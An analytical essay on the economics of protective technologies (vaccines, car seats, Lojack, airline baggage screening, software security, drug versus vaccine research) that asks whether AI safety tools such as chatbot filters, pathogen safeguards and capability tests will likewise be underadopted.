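# Why protective technologies are underadopted and whether AI safety tools will share that fate

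## What counts as a protective technology, and when is it underadopted?

A protective technology is one whose main benefit is to make some harm less likely or less severe. Examples include vaccines, seat belts, smoke alarms, flood barriers, software patches that close security holes before attackers can use them, and the methods developers use to try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing damage. The standard economic reason to expect too little of such technology is that much of its benefit goes to people who never paid for it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, applied this reasoning to safety in general. He argued that to the extent everyone shares in a society's safety whether or not they pay, markets can be expected to supply too little of it. Whether this holds for actual technologies is harder to settle, and the answer depends a good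 deal on what counts as protective and what counts as too little.

### The edges of the class

One rough test of whether a technology is protective is how useful it would be if the harm it guards against didn't exist. A seat belt would be useless in a world without crashes. Brakes also protect people, but they would still be worth having because drivers need to stop, and good brakes help sell a car even to a buyer who never thinks about accidents. Protectiveness therefore comes in degrees, and many familiar products fall somewhere in the middle.

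*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divides risk-reducing technologies into defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A vaccine is defensive because it blocks a harm that comes from elsewhere. Brakes are a safety technology because they make a dangerous machine less dangerous. A low-emission power source is a substitute for a more harmful one. It is especially unclear which substitutes count as protective, since a household with solar panels may care only about its electricity bill.

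A device can also protect one party and endanger another. One of Nielsen's examples is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts argued that a country behind such a shield would fear retaliation less and so be readier to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Even vaccines, which Nielsen thinks are protective on balance, could serve a state planning biological warfare. He reports that well-informed people have told him brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive, and that others have told him the opposite with equal confidence. He finds current technologies easier to sort, and treats flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as clear cases.

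The definition of a protective technology can determine whether such technologies appear underadopted. Protection will seem to sell quite well if the list includes brakes and solar panels, but badly if it includes only products with no other use. A fair comparison has to rely mainly on the clear cases and treat mixed products separately, because people buy mixed products for their other benefits and get the protection along with them.

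### Invention, production, adoption, correct use

Protection can fall short at four stages: nobody invents the technology, nobody produces it where people need it, people who could use it don't, or they use it wrongly. The third is a failure of adoption.

*What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) gives the textbook account of why firms do too little research. A firm that does research adds to a stock of knowledge from which others profit without paying. Patents let the firm keep most of the return on a particular invention, but basic research is much harder to own, and governments usually have to subsidise it to get enough. This applies to research on entertainment as much as to research on vaccines, so it is a reason to expect too little invention of every kind. It would predict a bias against protective inventions only if a larger share of their value went to people who don't pay for it.

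Underadoption can begin at the production stage, which is easy to overlook. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, which the police can switch on remotely to find the car after a theft. It went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 but served only 12 markets by the end of 1994, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). Gonzalez-Navarro's *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008) explains that the company needed lengthy agreements with the local police, regulatory approval and a network of tracking equipment before it could serve any customers in a new place. The firm that brought Lojack to Mexico faced so much risk from these costs that it signed an exclusive deal with Ford to be sure of one large buyer. Drivers outside the covered areas may well have wanted the device, but they had no recovery service to buy.

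Children's car seats show why adoption and correct use need separate figures. *Results of the National Child Restraint Use Special Study* (Greenwell, 2015) reports that in a nationally representative US survey from 2011, 94 percent of children up to the age of 8 rode in a car seat or booster seat. But inspectors found at least one misuse in 46 percent of the seats, and in 61 percent of the forward-facing ones. The study counted any mistake in installing the seat or strapping in the child that may reduce protection in a crash, so the figure does not mean that nearly half the children rode unprotected. Misuse reduces the benefit of car seats, but the benefit is still large. Earlier research on seats as people actually used them, presumably including mistakes, found that in passenger cars they cut the risk of fatal injury by 71 percent for infants and 54 percent for toddlers.

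Non-use and misuse also have different causes and, to some extent, different cures. *Child Passenger Safety State of Knowledge* (Passarge, Barlow and colleagues, 2026) reviewed two decades of US research and found that children were more likely to ride unrestrained on short trips and in taxis, and less likely where the law was stricter. Misuse was associated with a lack of knowledge and experience, and with seats that were hard to use. Hands-on training appeared to work better than passive instruction.

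A smoke alarm adoption rate near 100 percent can hide a serious shortfall among the people at greatest risk. ANSI's *NFPA Promotes Smoke Alarm Week Theme* (2024) reports that nearly all US households now have at least one alarm, though 61 percent test theirs less often than experts recommend. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) found that between 2012 and 2016, 40 percent of home fire deaths occurred in homes with no alarm, and another 17 percent in homes where an alarm was present but failed to operate. The small minority of households without alarms may differ from others in ways that make fires deadlier anyway, so we can't attribute all of those deaths to the missing alarm.

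### Measuring against the social optimum

A protective technology is underadopted when one more user would save society more than it costs. Suppose a device costs 100, and would save its owner 80 in expected losses (the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability) and save other people 60. A potential buyer rationally declines, because 80 is less than 100. But society, including the buyer, would have saved 140, so it loses a net 40 when the sale doesn't happen.

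Suppose instead that the device saves other people only 10. The total saving is then 90, which is less than the cost of 100, so declining is the right decision for everybody. Some harm occurs that the device would have prevented, but the device is not underadopted. The table adds two further cases.

| Cost | Saves the owner | Saves others | The owner's decision | Net effect on society of buying | Result |
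|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 60 | Declines | +40 | Underadoption |
| 100 | 80 | 10 | Declines | −10 | Declining is right |
| 100 | 120 | 60 | Buys | +80 | Buying is right |
| 100 | 120 | −50 | Buys | −30 | Overadoption |

Economists call the effect on others an externality, meaning a cost or benefit to people outside the decision or sale. *Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard. The orchard bears more fruit whether or not the neighbour buys any honey. As the row with savings of 120 and 60 shows, an externality does not by itself cause underadoption. It does so only when the owner's own saving is too small to justify the purchase but the total saving is large enough to justify it.

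A public good is a more extreme case. People cannot be excluded from it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. If Bob pays for a streetlight outside his house, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it, and her doing so leaves no less light for him. Each would therefore like the other to pay. Most protective devices are not public goods. A dose of vaccine can be used by only one person, and a clinic can refuse to give it. The public good is the lower level of infection that results when many people are vaccinated. Knowledge of how to make the vaccine is also close to being a public good, unless a patent protects it.

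Helbling describes the classic remedy, which the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920: the government pays the buyer an amount equal to the benefit to others. In the example where others gain 60, the subsidy lowers the price to 40 and the owner buys. Where others gain only 10, the price falls to 90 and the owner still declines, which is the right decision because the combined benefit is less than the device's full price. Private bargaining can sometimes achieve the same result. If the whole 60 went to one neighbour, that neighbour could offer the owner 30 towards the device and both would be better off. If it were spread over 6,000 strangers who each gained a hundredth of a unit, nobody would organise the collection.

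Lojack is a real example, and a more lopsided one than the invented device. Thieves in the United States could not tell which cars carried a transmitter, so every car became a riskier target. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the economist Steven Levitt, whose study the NBER article summarises, estimated that three Lojacks in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Owners also benefited directly, since police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars with Lojack, against roughly 60 percent of stolen cars overall, and the average loss per theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000. But the owner and the insurer together received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Uninsured drivers in high-crime areas still had reason to buy Lojack, but insured drivers had much less, because the insurer bore most of the loss and the premium discounts that some insurers offered were far too small to make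 up the difference.

The same device could also harm bystanders. In Mexico, Ford's dealers advertised which models came with Lojack, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro found that thefts of the equipped cars fell by about 55 percent, but that thefts of unequipped cars in neighbouring states replaced most of the thefts averted. This is the situation in the table's bottom row, or at least a step towards it. Because protection can shift harm to third parties instead of helping them, we can't assume that it is always underadopted.

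### Two weaker claims

Incomplete adoption doesn't prove underadoption, though people often treat it as proof, because owners differ in how much they stand to lose. Suppose the price stays at 100 and the saving to others at 60, but the owner's own saving varies. People will buy if they save at least 100 themselves, while the social optimum includes everyone who saves at least 40. The missing adopters are those who would save at least 40 but less than 100, and people who would save less than 40 are right to go without. The size of each group depends on the case.

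The benefit to others can also stop growing as use spreads. In Mexico, the share of equipped cars with an active Lojack fell from 100 percent when the cars were new to 40 percent at three years old, but the effect on thefts stayed roughly constant. Gonzalez-Navarro inferred that deterrence may reach its maximum well below 40 percent coverage, perhaps nearer the 1.5 to 2 percent that Ayres and Levitt had studied in the United States. The comparison with the United States is only suggestive, because Lojack reached the public in very different ways in the two countries. But if it is even roughly right, the best level of adoption would leave most cars without a Lojack.

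The other weak claim is that a protective technology spreads more slowly than something like the mobile phone. This compares speeds, but underadoption concerns the level of use. A phone is useful to its buyer on the first day, while a smoke alarm may hang on the ceiling for thirty years without a fire. Slow uptake can be sensible while early versions are expensive or unreliable, and a technology can spread very fast and then stop before reaching the people who need it. Slow uptake is evidence of underadoption when the device was already worth its full cost while people were going without it, but showing this takes figures for costs and savings in those years as well as a diffusion curve.

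Underadoption can also occur without an externality. If a device costs 100 and would save its owner 120, an owner who estimates the saving at 70 will decline it and forgo a net gain of 20, even if the device affects no one else. Owners may decline protection because they misjudge the risk or because they aren't paid for the benefits to others, and these causes are often hard to tell apart.

### AI safety tools

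An AI safety tool is a technique, product or test meant to reduce harm from AI systems, whether developers build it into a model or apply it from outside. These tools differ greatly in who benefits from them.

Some AI safety tools improve the product for its buyer. A filter that stops a shop's chatbot from inventing a refund policy saves the shop money and embarrassment, so the shop has good reason to pay for it. Other tools mainly protect third parties. A safeguard that blocks instructions for making a dangerous pathogen does almost nothing for an honest customer, who may find it a nuisance when it blocks a legitimate question about biology. In the earlier example, this would be like a device that might save its owner 5 and others 135, which is worth as much to society as before but gives the owner little reason to buy it.

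Other protective technologies only produce information about risk, such as a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. A test result protects nobody until someone acts on it. Once published, it is close to a public good, because any number of people can read it and the tester can charge few of them. If a developer keeps the result private, only that developer is warned.

Like brakes, some AI safety techniques have both protective and commercial value. A technique that makes a model follow its user's intentions more reliably may prevent accidents and also make the model sell better. Nielsen has argued that some AI safety work has plausibly sped up the development of more powerful AI, partly for reasons like this. Whether AI safety tools are underadopted will therefore probably vary by tool. If private benefit drives adoption, chatbot filters should spread readily, while pathogen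 safeguards should need outside pressure or support.

Is there a systematic bias against protection that leaves adoption of protective technologies, as a class, further below the social optimum than adoption of other technologies? If so, does it carry over to AI, where a few large developers make many of the decisions that millions of drivers and householders make in the older cases?

The answers bear on differential technological development (DTD), the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the term, and *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) discusses a closely related strategy under another name. Bostrom wanted defences in place before dangerous capabilities reached many people, which requires deployment as well as invention. If protection fails mostly because the technologies haven't been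 invented, funding research is the right response. If it fails mostly at adoption, the same money may produce excellent tools that hardly anyone uses. And if there is no bias against protective technologies, at least some of the tools that DTD's supporters want to fund would have arrived anyway.

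## Why might markets supply too little protection?

Insured drivers had little reason to buy a Lojack because most of the benefit went to strangers. Markets can also supply too little protection when one party's safety depends on what others do, when buyers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, or when the firm that causes the damage is too poor to pay for it. Each cause applies only under certain conditions, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

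### Other airlines' bags

An airline that screens its own passengers' luggage can still lose a plane to a bomb that another airline failed to catch. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) used this problem in *Interdependent Security* to analyse situations in which one party's safety depends on whether others also protect themselves.

Kunreuther and Heal model two identical airlines. Screening costs each airline c per trip and removes all risk from the bags it checks in itself. An airline that doesn't screen has a probability p of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a probability q of passing one to the other airline, which has no time to check transferred bags. An airline that suffers an explosion loses L, and they assume that two explosions are no worse than one.

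If the other airline screens its bags, an airline faces a risk only from its own. Its expected loss without screening is pL, so screening is worth the cost whenever c is less than pL.

If the other airline doesn't screen, an airline that does will pay c and still face an expected loss of qL from transferred bags. If it doesn't screen either, it expects to lose pL from its own bags and another (1 − p)qL from transferred bags, because a transferred bomb adds to the loss only when its own bags have done no harm. Screening therefore costs less if c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L. This condition is stricter than c < pL because screening its own bags doesn't help the airline when a transferred bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway.

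In the paper's worked example, p is 0.2, q is 0.1, L is 1,000 and c is 185. These probabilities are far too high for air travel, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The table gives the expected cost to one airline.

| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline doesn't | 200 | 280 |

If both airlines screen, each pays 185, and an airline that stopped would raise its cost to 200. If neither screens, each expects to lose 280, and an airline that started alone would raise its cost to 285. Both outcomes are stable, although each airline is 95 better off when both screen. Two sensible airlines could therefore go on not screening just because each expects the other not to screen.

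A subsidy of just 6 to one airline would get both to screen. It would make screening worthwhile for that airline whatever the other did, and the other would then screen without a subsidy, because 185 is less than 200. Together, the airlines would save 190.

If screening cost 250, a small push would no longer get both airlines to screen. The airlines would still be better off if both screened, because each would bear a cost of 250 instead of 280. But an airline whose rival screened could cut its own cost to 200 by not screening. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each airline does better by not screening whatever the other does, so the only stable outcome is that neither screens. Getting both to screen would take a lasting subsidy, fine or rule that covers both. If screening cost more than 280, it would cost more than it saved, and the airlines would be right not to screen.

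So a small push works only when screening costs between 180 and 200, and that range shrinks quickly as the risks get smaller. If p and q are both one in a thousand and L is a million, a small push works only for costs between 999 and 1,000, while costs from 1,000 to 1,999 create a prisoner's dilemma. For two airlines facing rare disasters, nearly all the underinvestment would come from the prisoner's dilemma, which a small push wouldn't fix.

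Computer networks are different because a virus, unlike a bomb, can strike every machine it reaches. With n machines, a protected one escapes infection from all its unprotected neighbours with probability (1 − q) multiplied by itself n − 1 times. A suitcase can end up on only one plane, so adding airlines spreads the danger instead of multiplying it. Applying Kunreuther and Heal's formulas to the same values of p, q and L gives the highest cost at which protection still pays when nobody else has it:

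| Number of parties | Airlines | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 |
| 10 | 180.9 | 77.5 |
| 50 | 180.9 | 1.1 |

If everyone else has protection, buying it is worthwhile at any cost up to 200 in every case. A computer owner on a network of fifty could therefore find the same software well worth buying at 150 or almost useless, depending on what the others had installed. A push toward adoption can work over a very wide range of costs here, but it may have to reach many of the fifty owners. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the analysis to unequal parties and gave conditions under which a change by some leads the rest to follow.

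The problem disappears if a party can protect itself against its neighbours. Kunreuther and Heal note that El Al, the Israeli airline, did this by screening transferred bags. The problem also weakens when protection gives the first adopter some private benefit. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, describe how two internet security protocols, SSH and IPsec, spread one firm at a time because each firm gained from using them internally. When they wrote in 2006, potential adopters of more secure versions of the internet's addressing and routing systems were still waiting for others to go first.

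Sometimes other people's protection reduces the need for one's own. If everyone around me is vaccinated, I am very unlikely to catch the disease and may not bother with the injection, so the model predicts that some people will get vaccinated and others won't, even if they are all alike. A visible burglar alarm has the opposite effect, because it sends the burglar next door and gives the neighbours more reason to buy one. Kunreuther and Heal's prediction of two stable outcomes, in which either everyone invests or no one does, therefore applies only when one person's protection gives others more reason to protect themselves.

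### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The airline game offers a yes-or-no choice, but most protection is a matter of degree, and its effect depends heavily on how individual efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied them to computer systems. Safety may depend on everyone's total effort, on the least effort anyone makes (the weakest link), or on the greatest (the best shot).

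Suppose ten firms rely on a shared system and each would lose 100 if it failed. A unit of effort costs 1, and x units of total effort reduce the probability of failure to e^(−x), so each further unit helps less than the one before. A firm acting alone will add effort until the next unit saves it only what it costs, which happens when 100e^(−x) = 1 and the probability of failure is 1 percent. Each unit saves the ten firms together ten times as much, so they should continue until the probability is 0.1 percent. With more firms, the ideal probability would be even lower, but the actual probability would stay at 1 percent.

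Varian's model also predicts that the party with the highest benefit relative to its cost will provide all the effort while everyone else free-rides. Economists' usual example of pooled effort is NATO, whose members share the protection that their combined forces provide. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, raises the possibility that a powerful state might similarly find some AI safety measures worth paying for alone, whatever others contribute. In Varian's model, the world would then have some protection, but less than would be worthwhile.

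Before the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, baggage security was close to a weakest-link system, in which everyone's safety depends on whoever does the least. The bomb was in a suitcase checked in at Malta and transferred at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either transfer. In such a system, participants have no reason to do more than the weakest one, because the extra effort is wasted. But they can't free-ride either, because doing less would lower their own safety along with everyone else's.

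A weakest-link system need not be underprotected. If all ten firms in the example are alike and each must make the same effort, each stops at a 1 percent probability of failure. This is also the best level for the group, since every improvement now costs ten times as much. Varian assumes that the firms settle on the best of many stable outcomes, which range down to no effort by anyone. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) partly supports this assumption. In its experiments, people who moved in sequence behaved much as the theory predicts, but people who had to choose simultaneously made only partial progress towards the ideal.

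Differences between the parties cause trouble. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1 for nine of the firms and 10 for the tenth. The tenth firm stops at a 10 percent probability of failure and the others have no reason to do better, although the best level for the group is 1.9 percent. The nine could pay all of the tenth firm's extra costs and still be much better off. The remedy here is to help the tenth firm, whereas a total-effort problem calls for a general subsidy.

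The search for a replacement for CFCs, refrigerant chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was roughly a best-shot problem, since one good substitute would be worth more than a dozen poor ones. Medical research is often similar. Varian's model predicts that only one party will make the effort, as in the total-effort case, and that it will do too little because it ignores the benefit to others. But a firm that can sell the best solution has a reason to invest that the parties in Varian's model don't have. According to Nielsen, the chemical company Du Pont stood to become a major seller of CFC substitutes, and it began looking for them more than a decade before it backed the switch away from CFCs.

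Many systems mix the three cases. Anderson and Moore point out that one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, while testing for vulnerabilities may depend on everyone's combined effort. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers.

### Safety that buyers can't see

A protective product can sell badly if buyers can't tell whether it works, even when it protects only its owner. The economist George Akerlof explained why with used cars. In Anderson and Moore's version of his example, a market has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which cars are good. At a price of $1,500, the average value, no owner of a good car will sell. Once the good cars leave the market, buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price falls to about $1,000.

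Anderson and Moore argue that the same thing happens with software. Customers can see features and release dates but not the absence of security holes, so they won't pay extra for secure code, and a company that spends months on testing loses market share to one that ships early. They add that new platforms, such as operating systems, have to attract other companies' products quickly, and strict security makes a platform harder for those companies to develop for. If they are right, security will be poor even where the buyer would be the main victim of an attack, which an externality alone would not explain.

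However, *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a blog post, argues that Akerlof's market needs an informed seller, whereas sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers. It cites a survey, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Anderson and Moore concede that vendors often don't know how secure their software is.

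The objection seems right to me in theory, but the market still fails, because buyers have no reason to pay more for a quality that nobody can measure. The objection does change the remedy, though. A seller who knows their product is good can offer a warranty that the seller of a bad one couldn't afford. If neither the seller nor the buyer knows, somebody has to find a way to measure security before a seller's promise is worth much.

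Certificates are the obvious remedy, but they help only if unsafe products fail the test, and they can make things worse. Anderson and Moore report a study by the economist Benjamin Edelman, who found that about 3 percent of websites were malicious, compared with about 8 percent of those certified by one large vendor. Dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable, and the certificate was apparently too easy to get.

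The lemons argument applies to any hidden quality, such as a sofa's durability, but it applies more strongly to protection because using a product reveals so little about how well it protects. The owner of a bad car finds out within months, but an insecure program that nobody has yet attacked can look the same as a secure one for years. The argument is much weaker where products fail often enough for customers to learn from each other's experiences, or where independent testers can measure safety cheaply.

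### Firms that can't pay for the damage

Courts can make a firm pay for the harm it does to outsiders, which in principle gives it a reason to buy protection for them. But a firm can't lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a party with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

Suppose a firm with only $30,000 has a 10 percent chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a precaution costing $2,500 would reduce the chance to 5 percent. The precaution is worth taking because it would prevent $5,000 of expected harm. Strict liability makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, however careful it has been, but this firm can pay at most $30,000. The precaution would therefore save it only 5 percent of $30,000, or $1,500, so it would decline. A firm with $100,000 would take the precaution because it would save the full $5,000.

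A negligence rule changes this result, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. The poor firm now takes the $2,500 precaution, since doing so spares it an expected loss of $3,000 (10 percent of $30,000). Shavell shows that, in general, negligence rules lead firms to take efficient care even when they are too poor for strict liability to have that effect. However, negligence rules don't stop a firm from entering a business it should stay out of. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage.

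Insurance would solve much of the problem if such firms bought it, but they have little reason to. If the firm with $30,000 bought full coverage, $7 of every $10 it paid would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

There is good evidence that firms invest less in protection when they are less liable for harm. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studies a US Supreme Court decision that made some parent companies less liable for their subsidiaries' environmental clean-up costs. Toxic emissions by those subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 percent. The increase appears to have come from lower investment in technology for reducing pollution, not from higher production.

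In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. If small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage, the rule should have affected them most. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers and barely changed among large ones. Some of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms cut production, and that most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

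Firms may also be able to pass a liability to someone who can't pay it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue US oil and gas wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. The transferred wells kept producing similar amounts, but the new owners were less likely to plug them. The wells that owners sell may differ from the ones they keep, which could affect this comparison. The potential scale is large because the United States has more than 2 million unplugged wells, many of which leak oil and brine, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*.

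Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions and price them, but where insurers can't, a fully insured firm has less to lose than an uninsured one. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of coverage and spends less on training and inspections because its premium doesn't depend on them. Another remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this may undesirably exclude some firms that would be willing to pay for the average harm they cause but couldn't pay for the worst case.

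The judgment-proof argument predicts too little protection mainly against very large harms to outsiders and, among small firms, against moderate ones as well. It doesn't apply to firms that can easily cover any damage they might do, and it is weaker where the precaution also protects the firm's own property.

### The safety loop

Commercial aviation is extremely safe even though it has these problems. Passengers can't inspect an airliner, a crash can cost more than a small manufacturer is worth, and every competitor benefits from knowledge of how to build safe planes. Nielsen attributes this safety to what he calls a safety loop, in which visible harm leads a market or a state to supply more safety.

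Nielsen's main example is the de Havilland Comet, the world's first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, and sales never recovered. Other manufacturers learned from this and built much safer jets. They didn't need to be persuaded that safety was a public good, because an airline that bought a dangerous plane would lose the plane and its passengers. Nielsen adds that companies in many industries, including food and toys, expect customers to avoid unsafe products and so make even the first version safe, though he acknowledges that regulators often helped.

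This seriously challenges the theory because the loop weakens each of the mechanisms above. A crash reveals a hidden defect to every potential buyer at once. The manufacturer then loses sales whether or not a court punishes it, although this loss, like a court's penalty, is limited by what the firm is worth. Customers also have a reason to pay for protection when they are the ones who would be harmed. On this view, the cases economists study are a biased sample, because they rarely write about the many dangers that sellers removed before anyone got hurt.

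Kunreuther and Heal's example of how protection fails, the Lockerbie bombing, also comes from aviation. The same industry can have a strong feedback loop for one danger and a weak one for another. When a defective Comet crashed, everyone knew who had made it. The Lockerbie suitcase passed through three airports before it destroyed a plane, and investigators needed many months of forensic work to establish where it had come from.

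Refrigerators show the same pattern within a single product. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. The harm was immediate and obvious, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. CFCs damaged the ozone layer, but this harm was invisible to individual owners, spread over the whole planet and took decades to understand. The market did not correct it as it had corrected the ammonia problem. Governments addressed it through the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, helped by Du Pont's commercial interest in the substitutes.

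Markets can supply too little protection when harm arrives late, even if it falls on the buyer. Nielsen lists added sugar and asbestos among the dangers that markets handled badly, and both hurt the people who used them. Markets can also supply too little when harm is quick but falls on someone else. Anderson and Moore recount that, around 2000, Varian observed that a computer owner might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping the hard disk but might not pay it to stop the same machine from being used in an attack on Microsoft.

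Protection also depends on whether victims can hold accountable those who could fix the problem. Anderson and Moore compare cash machine fraud in two countries. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could generally avoid refunds by insisting that their systems were secure. They spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who could dismiss complaints became careless. Two countries are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that spending is a poor measure of how much protection people get.

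The loop depends on accidents that leave people able to learn from them, a limitation that Nielsen's successful examples tend to hide. Manufacturers learned from the Comet crashes because the industry survived them. Where the first accident could be catastrophic, protection depends entirely on anticipation, and people have to agree about a danger that none of them has seen. Nielsen argues that societies can do this, and that they respond better the worse the threat they expect, but he thinks agreement will be especially hard to reach about very powerful AI. He does credit the loop with some of the training methods that make chatbots behave acceptably. Chatbot failures embarrass the company that sells them, often within hours.

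### Conditions to test

The mechanisms and the safety loop disagree less about whether markets protect people than about when. Together they give several predictions to hold against the historical record:

- **Who benefits.** Of two technologies that prevent the same amount of harm at the same cost, buyers should adopt the one that mostly protects its owner more widely.
- **What others do.** Where protection pays only if others have it too, adoption should be nearly universal or nearly absent, and a temporary push should have lasting effects. Where people can free-ride, adoption should settle somewhere in between and fall back when the push ends.
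- **Whether buyers can see quality.** A reliable public test should raise sales of the safer products. If it doesn't, hidden quality was not the main obstacle.
- **Who can pay.** Firms that could cause more damage than they can cover should protect less than richer firms in the same business, and the gap should narrow when they have to insure.
- **How soon the harm shows.** Protection should improve quickly after harm that is sudden and easy to trace, and slowly after harm that takes decades to appear.

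If a technology met all the favourable conditions and still spread poorly, that would be evidence that these conditions do not explain adoption. The cause might instead be how people judge risks, or how they decide whether to spend money on protection against events that may never happen.

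## Does research money favour profitable inventions over protective ones?

Medicine is the best place to look for a bias against inventing protective technologies, because a vaccine and a drug can target the same disease. *Preventives Versus Treatments* (Kremer and Snyder, 2015) examined 58 infectious diseases that US health authorities track and found that 37 percent had a vaccine and 76 percent had a drug. Vaccines may be harder to make, but Kremer and Snyder also argue that a company can earn less from a vaccine than from a drug, even if the vaccine works perfectly and costs nothing to produce.

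A drug is also protective, since it makes a harm less severe. So the comparison is between protection people buy before they fall ill and protection they buy afterwards. It doesn't measure whether research money favours entertainment over medicine.

### Selling before anyone is ill

Suppose 100 people would each pay 100,000 to avoid an illness. Ninety have a 10 percent risk of catching it, and the other ten are certain to catch it. People know their own risk, but the company doesn't, so it has to charge everyone the same price. (This is Kremer and Snyder's example with larger sums.)

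| Product | Price | Buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, priced for everyone | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Vaccine, priced for those at highest risk | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Drug | 100,000 | 19 | 1,900,000 |

The vaccine earns less because its buyers differ in risk when they buy it, whereas the 19 people who buy the drug are already ill and all have the same reason to pay. If all 100 people had started with a 19 percent risk, the company could have sold each of them a vaccine for 19,000 and earned the same 1.9 million.

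This can lead a company to develop the wrong invention. Suppose the vaccine would cost 1.1 million to develop and the drug 1.8 million. Either would remove the whole burden of the disease, so society should choose the vaccine and save 700,000. But the company would lose 100,000 on the vaccine and make 100,000 on the drug. If the drug cost 2 million to develop, the company would develop neither, even though the vaccine would be worth 800,000 more to society than it cost.

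The gap widens when there are many more people at low risk. Adding 900 people with a 1 percent risk and 9,000 with a 0.1 percent risk raises the drug's revenue to 3.7 million, but the vaccine still can't earn more than 1 million at any price. Rare diseases whose risk falls mostly on a few people can therefore produce an enormous bias toward drugs. But if more than 74 percent of people would catch the disease, a vaccine can always earn at least half as much as a drug.

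Kremer and Snyder used a 2010 US health survey to see how large the gap might be for real diseases. They estimated people's risk of sexually transmitted infections from their reported number of partners, and their risk of a heart attack from age, smoking, cholesterol and similar factors. Then they calculated what a perfect preventive would earn at its most profitable price, as a percentage of what a perfect treatment would earn.

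| Disease | If people differ only in risk | If they also differ in income |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 27% | 38% |
| Heart attack | 43% | 62% |
| HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer | 55% | 80% |

Income narrows the gap partly because people at high risk tended to be poorer, so buyers varied less in what they would pay for a preventive. These products are hypothetical, and a monopolist sells them directly to patients, whereas insurers and governments buy many real vaccines. Kremer and Snyder find that such buyers reduce the bias but don't remove it if they negotiate the price after the company has paid for the research.

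Kremer and Snyder tested this on real products by picking out, from the 58 diseases, those that mainly threaten an identifiable group, such as hospital patients, people who handle animals or those living in a particular climate. These diseases were 41 percentage points less likely than the others to have a vaccine, but only 5 points less likely to have a drug, and the drug gap could easily be chance. A simple lack of demand should have held back drugs as well. The vaccine gap was still 37 points after they allowed for the type of organism, how common the disease was and whether it began in childhood.

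I find this suggestive but fragile. The sample is small, nobody could measure how hard the science was for each disease, and the difference between vaccines and drugs stopped being statistically significant when sexually transmitted infections were excluded.

The bias can also favour vaccines over drugs. Only about 5 percent of polio infections cause any symptoms, and about 0.5 percent cause severe nerve damage. People who haven't yet caught polio can't know how badly it would affect them, so they might all pay a similar amount for a vaccine. Patients who have caught it differ greatly in what they would pay for a drug. When Kremer and Snyder wrote, polio had vaccines but no good drug treatment, although scientific reasons may explain that just as well.

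The disadvantage of selling protection in advance is real, but it disappears if everyone faces the same risk or the seller can charge by risk. It doesn't depend on delay, since the customers in the model are perfectly patient, or on externalities, the benefits to people other than the buyer.

### Eighteen years for one trial

Preventives also tend to take longer to test. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. It took 3 years to test a treatment for cancer that had spread and 18 years to test one for cancer that hadn't, because patients in the second trial lived much longer and researchers had to wait to see whether the treatment extended their lives. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

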